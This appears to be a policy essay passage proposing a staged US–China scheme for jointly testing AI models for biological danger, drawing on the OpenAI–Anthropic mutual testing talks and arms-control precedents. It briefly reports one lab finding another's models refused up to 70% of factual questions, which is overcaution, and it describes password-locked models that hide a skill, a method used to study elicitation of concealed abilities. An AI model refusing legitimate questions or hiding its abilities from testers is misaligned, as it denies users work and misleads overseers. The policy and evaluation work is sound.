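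The international network of testing institutes is the closest thing to a joint testing body, but it does not certify anything, and China was not a founding member. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) urged the United States to keep its leading role because the network would help shape practices that mostly affect American companies. Beijing could use the same reasoning to withhold Chinese models from it.

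Singapore is a more plausible intermediary. It has already led multilingual tests for the network and has good relations with both powers. But it also depends on both, and the November chip rule applies to it. If Singapore declared a Chinese or American model dangerous, it could expect pressure from that model's home country. It would be safer in a clerical role, keeping the sealed test questions, choosing at random which tests to repeat, and confirming that both laboratories used the same model file.

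Hostile states have sometimes accepted outside judges as well. In 1981, a year after breaking off diplomatic relations, the United States and Iran set up a claims tribunal in The Hague. Each country appoints three of its nine members, and the other three come from third countries. The tribunal continued after two Iranian members assaulted a Swedish colleague in 1984, and it has settled thousands of claims. But winning American claimants could collect from an account that already held Iranian money, so the awards did not depend on Iran's willingness to pay each time. States in an AI agreement would have nothing comparable to deposit. Such a panel could still settle a narrow question of fact, such as whether a laboratory had followed the method.

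The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, will be based in Shanghai, and its founding members include Russia and Indonesia. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists promoting international cooperation and governance among its aims, but not testing models. At the launch, Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the Global South's call, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that every nation needs "a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The organization may well give smaller countries a seat, but if it examined models it would have the reverse of the network's problem, because American developers would be very unlikely to submit theirs to a body that Beijing founded and hosts.

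The United Nations includes both powers but has very little capacity for testing. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments. The panel reviews existing research and has no mandate to inspect laboratories. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. Some hope for an AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats full inspections of data centres as a long-term goal, because the IAEA agreed its model text for inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

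### Two companies that nearly agreed

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried examining each other on a small scale. They tested each other's public models and published the results, including unfavorable ones. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

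In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding version of their mutual stress testing. Under the proposed terms reported in Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would access the other's models through the paid developer API, neither would keep the other's data, and unreleased models would be excluded.

Reports disagree about the outcome. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the talks as still under way. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) wrote, relying on a podcast's summary, that the companies had abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. The Information's original report was titled *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, and "neared" fits Ehsan's version better.

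Ehsan suggests two obstacles, though neither is confirmed as a reason for the outcome. A tester could use the answers to train its own model. A rival's written warning would also become evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway and it did harm. Governments worry less about lawsuits, but ignoring a documented Chinese warning would embarrass Washington if a disaster followed. The risk of embarrassment would be an advantage of the arrangement, because it would give the warned government a reason to act.

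OpenAI has been much more open with testers who don't sell a competing model. In November 2026 it signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can get source code, training data and some unreleased models, depending on the work. Washington and Beijing have no independent testers whom both trust with that much access. Two American companies under the same courts planned to test each other's public models only, so the two governments should probably begin with public models too.

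### A path for the United States and China

Before the September 2026 talks, a Chinese state television post set out two conditions for discussing AI with Washington: the two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and American rules should bind American companies as well. The Center for American Progress paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the second condition is mostly met already. It also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities, and suggests a working group to find out what Beijing means. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, a Tsinghua University scholar, likewise favors practical cooperation alongside competition.

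A working group could start with a single danger. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) names four on which governments are converging: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems their operators cannot control. Both states want to keep their cyber operations secret, and they would never agree on what counts as manipulation. Loss of control is hard to define. Asia Society thinks biological, nuclear and similar risks may be the easiest place to begin, since neither government wants others to acquire such weapons. American officials have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear danger since April 2024, but in a top-secret setting that could not admit Chinese observers. That leaves biology, in particular whether a model can help someone without laboratory training produce a dangerous pathogen.

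The table sets out four steps. Its numbers are only suggestions.

| Step | Evidence needed to go on | What each side reveals | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write shared test items | Trained biologists score far better than beginners, and markers from both countries agree on 90% of a sample of answers | Which skills its scientists consider dangerous | Someone leaks the items, or a government ties the work to chips or tariffs |
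| Test the same open-weight models in parallel | Scores stay within an agreed margin in two rounds, and both laboratories find a deliberately hidden skill | How good its testers are | The laboratories cannot explain a large gap, or a government advertises the scores as a victory |
| Observe tests of closed models already on sale | Visitors see the record of every run and can account for every planned test | How its model behaves without safeguards, and how its laboratory works | The host withholds records, or a visitor copies answers |
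| Recognise results for biological danger only | A year of observed tests without an unexplained discrepancy, and legal power on both sides to hold back a model that fails | Every result for this danger, including failures | A government orders a laboratory to falsify results, or lets a developer release a model that failed |

Questions about real pathogens would be dangerous, so the test should cover harmless microbes that require the same laboratory skills. Each country could write 200 questions and translate them into the other's language. The score would measure danger only indirectly. If trained biologists scored no better than beginners, the test would not even measure laboratory skill, and the two sides would have to start again.

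For the parallel tests, each laboratory would examine one Chinese and one American open-weight model and check that both had identical files. They would exchange sealed scores at the same moment, so that neither could adjust its result to match. Suppose each laboratory runs all 400 items once. Even if every answer were as unpredictable as a coin toss, the two scores would fall within about 7 percentage points of each other 95% of the time, since

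1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 400) ≈ 0.07.

A larger gap would usually mean that the laboratories had done something differently, and they could then compare records item by item.

Two laboratories could agree that a model lacks an ability only because both tested it carelessly. Singapore could therefore supply an extra model, trained to show some harmless skill only after the user enters a password. Researchers already build such "password-locked" models to study how well testers can draw out hidden abilities. If a laboratory misses the skill, it is not ready to judge that another model lacks an ability.

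Observed tests require more trust, because visitors cannot repeat them at home. The two visits should happen in the same month and last equally long, so that neither country has to go first. The visitors would choose the items on the day and, like ABACC's inspectors, write down their own conclusions before discussing them with anyone. The risk of the model being copied should be manageable, because 400 items with ten attempts at each would produce only 4,000 answers. By comparison, in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 16 million exchanges to copy its models.

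In the last step, the American centre would stop running its own biological tests on every new Chinese open-weight model and would instead accept pre-release test results from an approved Chinese laboratory. A Chinese laboratory would do the same for American open-weight models. Each side could still repeat one test in five, chosen at random. A laboratory that falsified three results would then have a 49% chance of having at least one of them retested, and one that falsified ten would have an 89% chance. Closed models could be included later if observers attended the tests. Every approval should expire after six months, or as soon as the developer retrains the model.

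The governments would also have to decide which models need the test. GCSP suggests a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations in training, combined with evidence of unusual ability. Computing power alone would be a poor guide because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less.

A failed test must have consequences, which may be the hardest condition for the United States to meet. Federal testing is still voluntary. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress, but a state law gives China no assurance about what the federal government will do. China's regulator can already block a public service, though it would need a rule that covered the danger being tested for and applied to downloadable models.

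Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier talks turned into airings of grievances or stopped over unrelated issues. The technical group should therefore meet on a separate schedule from the trade consultations. Either government could immediately suspend a laboratory it doubted by giving written reasons. During the suspension, the laboratory's new results would not count, but other laboratories' results would stand, and the incident channel and technical meetings would continue. The laboratory could clear itself by repeating the disputed test in front of observers.

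The suspension would lapse after 60 days unless the complaining government had produced evidence or asked for a repeat. The 1998 trade agreement had no such limit. Nobody could force Washington or Beijing to respect the deadline, and either could use a suspension as leverage, as China reportedly did with its Airbus approvals. But if a suspension continued past 60 days without evidence, the government that imposed it could no longer plausibly call it a safety measure.
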